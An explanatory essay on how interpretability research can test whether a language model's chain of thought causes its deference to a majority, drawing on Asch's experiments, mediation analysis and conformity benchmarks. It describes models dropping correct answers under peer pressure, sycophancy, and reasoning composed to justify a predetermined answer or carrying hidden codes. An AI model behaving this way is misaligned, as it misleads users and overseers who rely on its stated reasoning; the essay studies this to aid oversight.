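# Mechanistic interpretability of conformity: does a language model's reasoning cause its deference to a majority?

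## Majority pressure and how a language model arrives at an answer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. This branch of AI research tries to explain what a network does by examining its computations. Researchers have begun to use it to study conformity, which means changing an answer towards the one a group of others has given. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, conform fairly readily. Developers often have several models work on the same question and paste each model's reply into the others' prompts. A model that answers correctly on its own will often drop that answer when the pasted replies agree on a wrong one. Majority pressure is text that reports several other agents agreeing on an answer. Sycophancy is a related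 behaviour in which a model agrees with a single user's stated view at the expense of accuracy.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and when a model switches its answer, the reasoning tends to support the new one, sometimes convincingly. That reasoning may have caused the switch, or it may only justify a switch that something else had already caused. The written text may not show which, because the question is about what happened inside the model. Psychologists faced much the same problem with people in the 1950s, in the experiments that introduced most of the vocabulary used to study conformity.

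### Asch's line experiments

The social psychologist Solomon Asch studied how people respond when a whole group contradicts something they can plainly see (*Opinions and Social Pressure*, 1955). Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one with a single line and the other with three lines of different lengths. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three matched the single line. All but one of the students were confederates of the experimenter, instructed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials (the critical trials). The one real subject sat near the end of the row, so he answered after hearing almost everyone else.

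Asch reported that people who judged such lines alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of critical judgements. Subjects varied widely. In the full report, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch counted 29 who never erred and 6 who erred on all twelve critical trials. Later studies broadly support Asch's average. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent among subjects paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent.

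Asch then varied the size of the majority. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger majorities made little further difference, with error rates of 37.1 per cent against seven opponents and 31.2 per cent against fifteen. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect than adding to its numbers. With one ally who gave the correct answer, subjects erred only a quarter as often. A dissenter who chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's also reduced errors, to 9 per cent. But when an ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, subjects' errors jumped to about the level of those who never had an ally.

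These numbers describe what subjects said aloud. Asch also interviewed every subject afterwards, and the interviews bear more directly on how reasoning relates to answers, because subjects who had given the same wrong answer seemed to have reached it in different ways. A few seemed unaware that they had yielded; one man who had yielded on every trial but one insisted that he had never reported an answer he believed to be wrong. Others saw the lines correctly but concluded that their eyes must be at fault, since so many people disagreed with them. Another group knew the majority was wrong and joined it to avoid looking peculiar. Asch classified these three groups as yielding at the level of perception, judgement and action, respectively.

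The sorting was based on subjects' accounts of themselves, which were not very reliable. All the yielding subjects underestimated how often they had conformed. One who had followed the majority on all twelve critical trials guessed that he had done so on perhaps a quarter or a third of them. His explanations did not fit together well: habit, the speed of the session, and a suspicion that the others were following one another. Asch conceded that, without a direct test, he could not establish whether the apparently unaware subjects really were unaware.

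### Two reasons to follow a majority

Psychologists often retell the experiments as a story about fear of standing out. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its classic findings, objects that about two thirds of the critical responses were independent, and that people may have followed the majority partly because they were unsure of the task and took the others' answers as information. Deutsch and Gerard had already distinguished informational from normative influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published the same year as Asch's magazine article. Earlier experimenters had lumped the two together. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and following others for that reason is informational conformity. Normative influence is influence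 to conform with another's "positive expectations", roughly those that bring good feeling when met and alienation when not. In the corresponding behaviour, normative conformity, someone follows others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, whatever is true.

To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard changed the social setting and kept the lines the same. Each subject made two series of 18 judgements. Those who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, with lights showing what the other participants had supposedly chosen, and they averaged 5.92. In a third version, also behind partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, and the average more than doubled, to 12.47. Nearly half of these subjects mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation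 to their group, which nobody in the version without a prize did.

Subjects behind partitions still erred more than people who judged alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence. They compared it to learning that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees with one's eyes. A person might well change his mind then, for reasons that have little to do with social pressure. Following a majority can therefore be sensible if the majority is usually right. Normative and informational influence commonly occur together, so a single act of conformity does not show which influence caused it.

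The distinction rests on human motives, so it applies imperfectly to language models. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, define it by behaviour. They test whether a model follows its peers more often when the prompt says that everyone will see its vote, on a matter with no correct answer, such as whether to display an apple or a banana. An experimenter can then measure normative conformity without claiming that the model wants acceptance.

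### How a transformer produces an answer

Researchers studying a language model have the direct test that Asch lacked, or at least the means to build one. They can measure, replicate and manipulate a model's internal operations in a way that nobody can with a brain (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Understanding what they measure requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

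A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from the company Meta). At every token's position there is a running vector to which each layer adds its output. This is the residual stream. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, a study of majority pressure, write the step from one layer to the next as

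$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)})$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are what that layer adds. The numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position are its activations.

The attention term moves information between positions. For each position, an attention layer identifies which of the current and earlier tokens are relevant and adds information from their residual streams to the stream at the current position. The formula omits those other positions for brevity. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately, transforming the information already collected there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers often locate more abstract processing in the MLP layers. *Where is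 the Mind?* (2026) pictures the residual stream as running vertically through the layers and attention as running horizontally across the text.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes the next token from the longer text. A language model produces all of its text by repeating these steps.

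*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. A report that three other models agree can therefore change the answer only by changing the residual stream somewhere between the report and the answer. Researchers can look for that change, although it may not be easy to recognise.

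A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates the answer, and each word becomes input for every later word. When the model produces the answer, its attention layers can draw on the question, the majority's message, the written reasoning, or any mixture of these, and the architecture does not fix how much each contributes.

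The answer may also depend little on the reasoning. The model processes the entire prompt, including what the majority said, before it writes the first word of its chain of thought. Its activations may already fix the answer by then, in which case the answer is pre-committed. An answer can also depend heavily on the token positions of the reasoning without depending on the reasoning's content. This is possible because an attention layer draws on the residual stream at earlier positions, which can hold information that earlier layers added from the prompt as well as the word at that position.

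### A switched answer with an argument attached

Kumarappan and Mujoo illustrate their methods with a question about the only thing that Kant says can be called good without qualification. The options are (A) right action, (B) good consequences, (C) happiness and (D) a good will. Given the question alone, the model picks D, which is correct. When the question follows a message in which three other models all argue for A, it picks A.

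In the main version of the experiment, the model must answer with a letter immediately. Suppose it instead reasons first, and writes that Kant located moral worth in acting from duty, that good consequences can come about by luck and happiness can fall to the wicked, and that what remains good in every circumstance is therefore the right action itself. Most of this is accurate, but the last step is wrong because for Kant an action gets its moral worth from the will behind it. A reader who did not know the Kant passage might well find this reasoning convincing and suppose that it shows why the model changed its answer.

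The paragraph shows that the model can defend A, but not that this reasoning led it to choose A. Language models can easily write fluent arguments for wrong answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo obtained the three peers' arguments by having ordinary language models argue for a wrong answer fixed in advance. The paragraph's position before the answer is also weak evidence, since it would come first even if the model was going to answer A anyway.

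Several processes could have produced this text. The peers' message may have raised A as a possibility, and the argument about duty then persuaded the model to choose it. In that case, the model would have stayed with D if it had written a different argument. Or the message may have settled the answer before the model wrote its first word, which would make the paragraph a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning reasoning written to support an answer that something else had settled. Or the message may have tilted the model only slightly towards A, and each sentence it wrote in favour of A then became input that tilted it further. In this third case, whether the reasoning caused the deference has no simple yes-or-no answer, because the reasoning contributed to the choice of A but the peers' message started the shift towards it.

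Checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the other models does not settle whether that reasoning caused its answer. Reasoning that never mentions them is an incomplete explanation, since they demonstrably changed the answer, but it may still contain the argument that decided it. Reasoning that does mention them ("three models agree, so I have probably misremembered") looks like informational conformity. However, some of Asch's subjects gave much the same explanation, and their interviews could not show whether it was their actual reason or just a respectable one to give.

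### What "mechanistic" means

Evidence from inside the model might distinguish these histories. Researchers usually call such evidence mechanistic, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of a network's internal circuits from methods that highlight important pixels. Most interpretability research at the time concerned image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of the phrase. In the narrow technical sense, the work must identify causal mechanisms in the model's intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies. The two cultural uses refer to work from one research community, which grew up around AI safety, or to interpretability research as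 a whole.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They accept only explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this means that an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that a test could refute. The first requirement excludes the method of picking tokens, which makes it a little awkward to apply to chains of thought, because the network and that method produce them together in a loop.

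The difference between the two technical senses matters for the Kant example, but the cultural senses hardly do. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from activations, and finds that it can detect "right action" before the model has written a word. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that many researchers now class probing as mechanistic, and in the broad sense it is. But the finding shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To meet the narrow sense, the researcher would have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Rewriting the paragraph about duty and observing the answer is also a causal test, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow definition excludes it because the test considers only the model's inputs and outputs.

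## What would show that reasoning drives an answer

Rewriting the model's paragraph about Kant and checking whether the answer changes can mislead us about whether the reasoning mattered. The answer may stay the same even though the reasoning produced it, because the peers' message would have produced the same answer without it. The answer may also change even though the model only wrote the reasoning to reach an answer that its peers had supplied. Telling these cases apart requires a more exact causal account.

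### The two routes from majority to answer

The causal graph has five parts: the question, the majority's message, an early internal state, the chain of thought and the answer. The early internal state is the model's activations after it has processed the prompt but before it has written any reasoning. Arrows run from the question and the majority's message to this early state, and from the early state to both the chain of thought and the answer. Another arrow runs from the chain of thought to the answer. The majority can therefore influence the answer either through the written reasoning or directly through the early state.

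Since the residual stream is the model's only internal channel, all of the majority's influence on the answer passes through the early state as a whole. Researchers usually examine only one layer and one position, which may carry only some of that influence, or none. The software also usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that slightly favours the wrong answer may generate reasoning for it on one run and against it on the next.

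The direct effect is the part of the majority's influence that does not pass through the chain of thought, and the indirect effect is the part that does. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Giving a patient the drug, but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it, would show the drug's direct effect. Withholding the drug, but giving him the aspirin he would have taken with it, would show the indirect effect. In conformity, the majority's message corresponds to the drug and the chain of thought to the aspirin.

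Let $m$ be 1 if the prompt contains the majority's message and 0 if it does not. Let $C_m$ be the reasoning that the model writes in that condition, and let $Y(m, c)$ be the probability that it gives the majority's wrong answer when the prompt is in condition $m$ and the reasoning before the answer is $c$. With $E$ standing for an average over questions and runs, the effects are

$$\text{total effect} = E[\,Y(1, C_1) - Y(0, C_0)\,]$$

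$$\text{direct effect} = E[\,Y(1, C_0) - Y(0, C_0)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[\,Y(0, C_1) - Y(0, C_0)\,]$$

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the last two formulas, in different notation, to study hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer.

Pearl calls these effects natural because the model would have written the reasoning anyway in one condition or the other. A controlled direct effect instead holds the reasoning at the same text throughout, such as a row of dots. The two effects can differ, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when he is given a drug, and whom the drug helps only if he has taken aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, since he would take no aspirin without it, but it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives him aspirin both with and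 without the drug. So deleting the reasoning from every run and swapping in reasoning from a run without a majority are different experiments that can give different results.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because, as Pearl notes, researchers would have to test the same patient both with and without treatment. This is much easier with a language model, because a researcher can ask it the same question twice and paste the reasoning from one run into the other. Pasting text leaves an ambiguity, however, because the activations at the positions of the pasted words may also hold information about the majority from the prompt. The formulas count that information towards the direct effect, since the words do not contain it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) replaces the activations at those positions instead. It warns that a result near zero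 need not mean that the model did not use its reasoning, since earlier layers may already have moved the relevant information elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose that researchers run a model on a large set of questions and obtain these invented rates of wrong answers:

| | Reasoning from a run without the majority | Reasoning from a run with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No majority in the prompt | 10% | 25% |
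| Majority in the prompt | 60% | 70% |

In ordinary runs, the model gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time without a majority and 70 per cent of the time with one, so the total effect is 60 percentage points. When the majority's message is in the prompt but the reasoning comes from a run without it, the model is wrong 60 per cent of the time, so the direct effect is 50 points. When the message is absent but the reasoning comes from a run with it, the model is wrong 25 per cent of the time, so the indirect effect is 15 points.

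The direct and indirect effects add up to 65 points, which is 5 more than the total. The difference is an interaction between the message and the reasoning. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it, which in this notation is

$$\text{interaction} = E[\,Y(1, C_1) - Y(0, C_1) - Y(1, C_0) + Y(0, C_0)\,]$$

and here comes to 70 − 25 − 60 + 10 = −5 points.

The interaction is negative because the reasoning has less effect when the prompt also contains the majority's message. Swapping in reasoning from a majority run raises the error rate by 15 points without the message, but by only 10 with it. On some questions the message alone is presumably enough to produce the wrong answer, so the reasoning cannot add an error there. Pearl shows that the parts add up to the total effect in linear systems, where each cause contributes the same amount regardless of the others,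 but a language model is not linear.

Some papers, including *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), make the parts add up by counting the interaction towards the indirect effect. The indirect effect in the example would then be 10 points instead of 15. The share of the majority's influence that goes through the reasoning could therefore be a quarter or a sixth, depending on the definition, so a claim about that share needs to state its definition.

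In the extreme case, the entire effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* uses an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act on the disease together. Neither has any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, describe a similar pattern with acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus. In their simplified account, the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if the reflux stops.

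This could happen with a model that writes, "The other agents have probably checked this, so I will go with their answer." In a prompt with no other agents, that sentence does not point to any answer and would probably have no effect. The majority's message might also have little effect without that sentence. A researcher who measured only the two separate effects would conclude that the reasoning had no effect, although the model's switch to the majority's answer depended on it. Reasoning that openly defers to the majority is especially likely to fail the test in this way.

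Averages also don't show how the effects are spread across questions. An indirect effect of 15 points could mean that the reasoning decides the answer on about one question in seven and has no effect on the rest, or that it makes the wrong answer a little more likely on every question.

### Four meanings of rationalisation

Researchers who call a chain of thought a rationalisation may mean that the model fixed its answer before the reasoning began, that the answer ignores the reasoning, that the reasoning affects the answer but the model composed it to reach that answer, or that the reasoning doesn't mention the majority. These meanings are easy to confuse. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced once the conclusion is already guaranteed, but tests for it by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes. Those tests show whether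 the answer depends on the reasoning, not when the model arrived at it.

Each of the four can occur without the others. For example, a model might have to multiply 17 by 24 after reading that three other agents agree on an answer. The correct working is 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168, which add up to 408.

Suppose the other agents say 408, and the model's activations already encode 408 before it writes anything. The model then multiplies correctly, using the same steps it would have used without them, and remarks that the others got the same result. If someone altered a step, it would give a different answer. The model would answer 408 without intervention, as its early activations indicated, but it still relied on its working. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found something similar in small open models with no majority involved. On one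 task, an answer could be read from the activations before the model reasoned, but misleading reasoning overturned it more often than not.

Now suppose the agents answer 418. The model works through the multiplication, gets 408, writes that the other agents disagree, and then answers 418. Its activations need not have favoured 418 at the start, because its attention layers can attend to the agents' message again when it answers. The reasoning doesn't drive this answer, even though the working is sound and mentions the majority.

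On another run, the model starts without a settled answer. Partway through, it writes that the others got 418, then that 7 × 24 is 178, which it adds to 240 to get 418. The answer follows from the working and would change if someone corrected 178 to 168. But the model wrote 178 in order to reach the others' answer.

Omission can be a fairly minor fault by comparison. The agents might show their working, including the line 7 × 24 = 178, and the model might copy it without saying where it came from. The model had no answer beforehand, it would have accepted whatever total the sum produced, and its answer depends on the sum. Its reasoning only fails to mention the majority. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect.

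Reasoning that the model composed to reach a particular answer passes a simple mediation test. If a researcher pastes the working that contains the convenient 178 into a prompt with no other agents, the model may well answer 418, because 240 and 178 add up to 418. The measured indirect effect is then large, and the researcher might report that the reasoning drives the answer. This is true in the limited sense that different reasoning would lead to a different answer, but the mediation formulas can't establish why the model wrote that reasoning.

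Changing the target is a better test for composed reasoning. If the agents say 428 instead, without showing any working, and the model now writes that 7 × 24 is 188, the mistake depends on the agents' answer. An ordinary arithmetic slip would still give 178 whatever the agents said. Researchers can also change the target inside the model by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text. When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player.

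### When either cause would have been enough

Experiments that remove something and observe the result usually rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses how this idea can mislead researchers studying neural networks. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused it to shatter.

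Philosophers call this overdetermination. The majority's message and the chain of thought could overdetermine a wrong answer in the same way. A researcher could then replace the reasoning or remove the message, and the other would still produce the wrong answer.

Whether an experiment detects this depends on which run it starts from. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent with neither cause and 70 per cent with the message, the reasoning or both. A researcher who starts from the run with a majority and removes the reasoning sees no change. The formulas above start from the run without a majority and add one cause at a time, so they give a direct effect of 60 points, an indirect effect of 60 and an interaction of −60. The large negative interaction is a sign of redundancy. As a general practice, Mueller recommends both disabling a component where it is active and activating it where it is not.

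A backup cause can also hide the actual one. Suppose Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. This is called preemption. In a model, the reasoning might normally produce the wrong answer, and the majority's message might produce it only if someone deletes the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning then leaves the answer wrong, so the reasoning seems to have had no effect, even though it caused the error in the undisturbed run. The message could equally be the cause and the reasoning the backup. All of these cases can give the same four error rates (10, 70, 70 and 70 per cent), so a researcher cannot tell them apart from the answers alone and would have to look inside the undisturbed run to see which route was active.

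Mueller cites cases of backup causes in which some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, take over when researchers disable others. But in 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that the contributions of different components usually add up, which makes each of them detectable.

Mueller also warns against inferring a causal chain from links tested separately. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one experiment might show that a majority changes some internal state, and another that changing this state can change the answer. Together, these results would not show that the majority changed the answer through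 that state, because the majority's message may also have triggered something that cancelled the effect. The inference is safer if all the influence has to pass through the state. This is true of the residual stream at all positions taken together, but not of most single components.

### Causing an answer and explaining it

Reasoning can cause an answer without explaining it accurately, and it can be convincing without doing either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output). They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge uses a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and relies on such an explanation of it.

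Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines matter particularly for conformity. They argue that people should not assess faithfulness by how good an explanation seems, since anyone who could recognise the model's real process would not need the explanation. They also argue that the assessment should not depend on the correct answers, because a model reaches wrong answers through some process too. A reader may find an argument less plausible because it ends in the majority's wrong answer, but that does not make it less faithful. Researchers do not always separate plausibility from faithfulness. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable.

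Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation leaves out part of the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the process differ. They prefer to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. This seems right for cases like the invented example, in which the reasoning influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

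Many experiments use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense, to mean that the answer depends on the chain of thought alone. In the corresponding causal graph, one arrow runs from the question to the reasoning and another from the reasoning to the answer, with no others. In 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that this graph is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in the ordinary sense. It is not necessary because the reasoning may accurately report a process that also settles the answer directly. For example, a model may know at once which language most people speak in Paris and still report correctly how the answer follows. If someone replaces its reasoning with a statement that everyone in France speaks Italian, the model can sensibly still answer French, but it would be unfaithful by the narrow standard. The graph is not sufficient because the answer may depend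 on the reasoning in a way readers would not guess, such as through a code hidden in the wording.

The point about sufficiency holds up well, even without a hidden code. When the model used 178 to reach 418, its answer depended on the working, and the majority could have influenced the answer entirely through that working. But the working still misrepresented why the model arrived at 418.

The point about necessity is correct in principle but less reassuring about conformity. In the Paris example, the model gives the answer it would have given anyway. When a majority has changed the answer, an accurate account must include that influence, either by mentioning the majority or by giving the argument through which it changed the answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the majority and the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the account is inaccurate. Even in the Paris example, accuracy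 is only assumed. The model may have gone straight from "Paris" to "French" and added a step about France because explanations usually contain one.

### People who misreport their own causes

People also give plausible explanations that turn out to be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected much of the evidence and added new experiments. In one, 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

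In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before naming examples of various products. Some pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", were meant to make them think of the detergent Tide. Such cues raised the frequency of the intended responses from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall the word pairs, but they tended to give other reasons for their choices, such as that their mothers used Tide. In an older experiment by Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many found a solution soon after Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, but fewer than a third eventually reported using this hint. Some had earlier seen a different, useless hint, and all of them credited that one.

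Two of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson review concern the influence of other people. Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, yet their subjects persistently denied that the others had affected them. Goethals and Reckman had high-school students discuss school busing, a policy for racial integration, in groups of three who shared an opinion. A confederate joined each group and argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original views, they remembered, on average, having opposed busing all along, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their position. The pressure came from one persuasive person rather than a majority, but the students' failure to notice it resembles what Asch suspected in some of his subjects.

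According to Nisbett and Wilson, people often explain their responses using general theories about what causes what, so their reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their pessimism about self-reports with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data.

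The comparison with language models is imperfect because Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were explaining responses they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it. Still, the experiments show that people can explain their responses fluently and sensibly without identifying the cause. Language models have learned from a great deal of text in which people explain themselves, so it would not be surprising if they could do the same.

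### What a full demonstration requires

A researcher would need to establish six things to show what part reasoning played in a case of conformity. Some of them can turn out either way, and the conclusion depends on the combination. If an early state encodes the new answer and the model uses it, but changing the reasoning makes no difference in either direction, then the answer probably did not depend on the reasoning. If changing the reasoning does make a difference, the researcher would still need to show that the model did not write the reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached.

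1. The majority changed the answer. The model has to answer the same question with and without the majority's message, several times in each condition if its answers vary by chance.

2. A state encoding the new answer existed before the reasoning. The researcher has to find it in activations from before the first word of the chain of thought, and has to distinguish "this is the answer the model will give" from "this is the answer the peers gave". The model could represent the peers' answer without adopting it.

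3. The model uses that state. Changing the state has to change the answer, the reasoning or both. A successful probe is not enough.

4. Changing the reasoning changes the answer, or it does not. The researcher should put reasoning from the majority run into the run without a majority, and the reverse. Otherwise a redundant cause, or one with a backup, may look like no cause at all.

5. The model selected the content of the reasoning to fit the answer, or it did not. One way to find out is to have the majority favour a different wrong answer, without giving arguments for it, and see whether the model's premises change to suit.

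6. Controls exclude general damage. A large enough disturbance can make a model answer almost at random, which on a balanced question with two options would flip about half of its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore compare their steering with equally large pushes in unrelated directions. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target, so that the answer has to change to one particular alternative and not merely get worse.

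## What behaviour shows about conformity

Researchers can test whether the majority changed the answer, the first item on that list, without looking inside the model. They usually write the other agents' replies themselves, as Asch scripted his confederates' answers, so only one model responds.

### Correct answers that models abandon

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, ran an early version of this experiment. They placed open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at the end of a written dialogue in which up to nine other participants gave the same answer. For factual questions, they used only those that the model answered correctly alone, and had the participants agree on a wrong answer. Every model conformed to some degree, and more often when it was less confident in its own answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they measured confidence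 as the probability that a model gave its chosen option when answering alone. This probability was higher for questions on which a model never conformed than for those on which it conformed at least once (p < 0.001). Llama-3-8B-Instruct also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate (correlation −0.777). Its accuracy hardly fell when the participants gave different wrong answers instead of a shared one, so their agreement mattered, not just their presence.

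*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six scripted agents answer before the model does. In the simplest misleading version, they agree on a wrong answer in a single round. In the "Trust" version, they answer correctly for several rounds before agreeing on a wrong answer. Weng and colleagues tested eleven models. On average, the largest model in each of five series lost 23.5 per cent of its correct answers in the simplest version and 31.3 per cent in the Trust version. The agents' earlier correct answers apparently made them more influential.

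BenchForm also has a "Doubt" version, in which the agents are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one. The models lost 47.2 per cent of their correct answers in this version, and Weng and colleagues count these losses as conformity too. But a model that gives up the correct answer here is moving away from what its peers have just said. It may have come to distrust them, which is a kind of social effect, but not conformity in the sense of a change towards the group's answer.

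Some changes of answer have little to do with what the peers answered. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models similar in size to Zhu's. The models answered each question, saw six peers' replies, and then answered again. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3 per cent of their answers. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the models always picked the most probable token. Being asked again seems to have been enough to change these answers, but the majority's effect was much larger. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers when the peers were split, with three of them right, and 62.9 per cent when all six gave the same wrong answer.

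### Asking the same question a hundred times

A model that slightly prefers one answer will often give another by chance, so a single switch may not be evidence of conformity. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) therefore repeated each question and compared the distributions of answers. They tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model first filled in the blank 100 times without answer choices. It then answered multiple-choice questions whose options included two words of interest, 100 times alone and 100 times with each group size. In the group versions, the prompt stated that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked whichever of the two words the model chose less often alone.

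The models shifted most when they had already written both words fairly often. In those cases, one other participant raised the less popular word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points. Conformity among Asch's subjects levelled off at about three opponents. Ten participants also produced a 30-point shift towards words the model had never written if those words were close in meaning to its favourite, but practically no shift if they were far from it in meaning.

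Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the first case informational influence and describe words that the model never wrote as closer to normative influence, though they don't claim that a model feels social pressure. The second label doesn't fit very well. A near-synonym can be acceptable to a model that didn't write it in 100 attempts, and other people's choices are then some evidence about which word suits the sentence. Pressure to agree should also have had some effect on the words far in meaning, since some of Asch's subjects named a line they could see was wrong. The study recorded only answers, so it doesn't show what part any reasoning played.

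Models also follow majorities when neither option is better. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, simulated groups of agents choosing between two arbitrary letters, and *Science Advances* published the final version in August 2026. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the other agents and their current letters, without its own previous choice, and replies only with the letter it wants to support. De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all of them now old. In groups of 50, nine of the ten closely followed the formula

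$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

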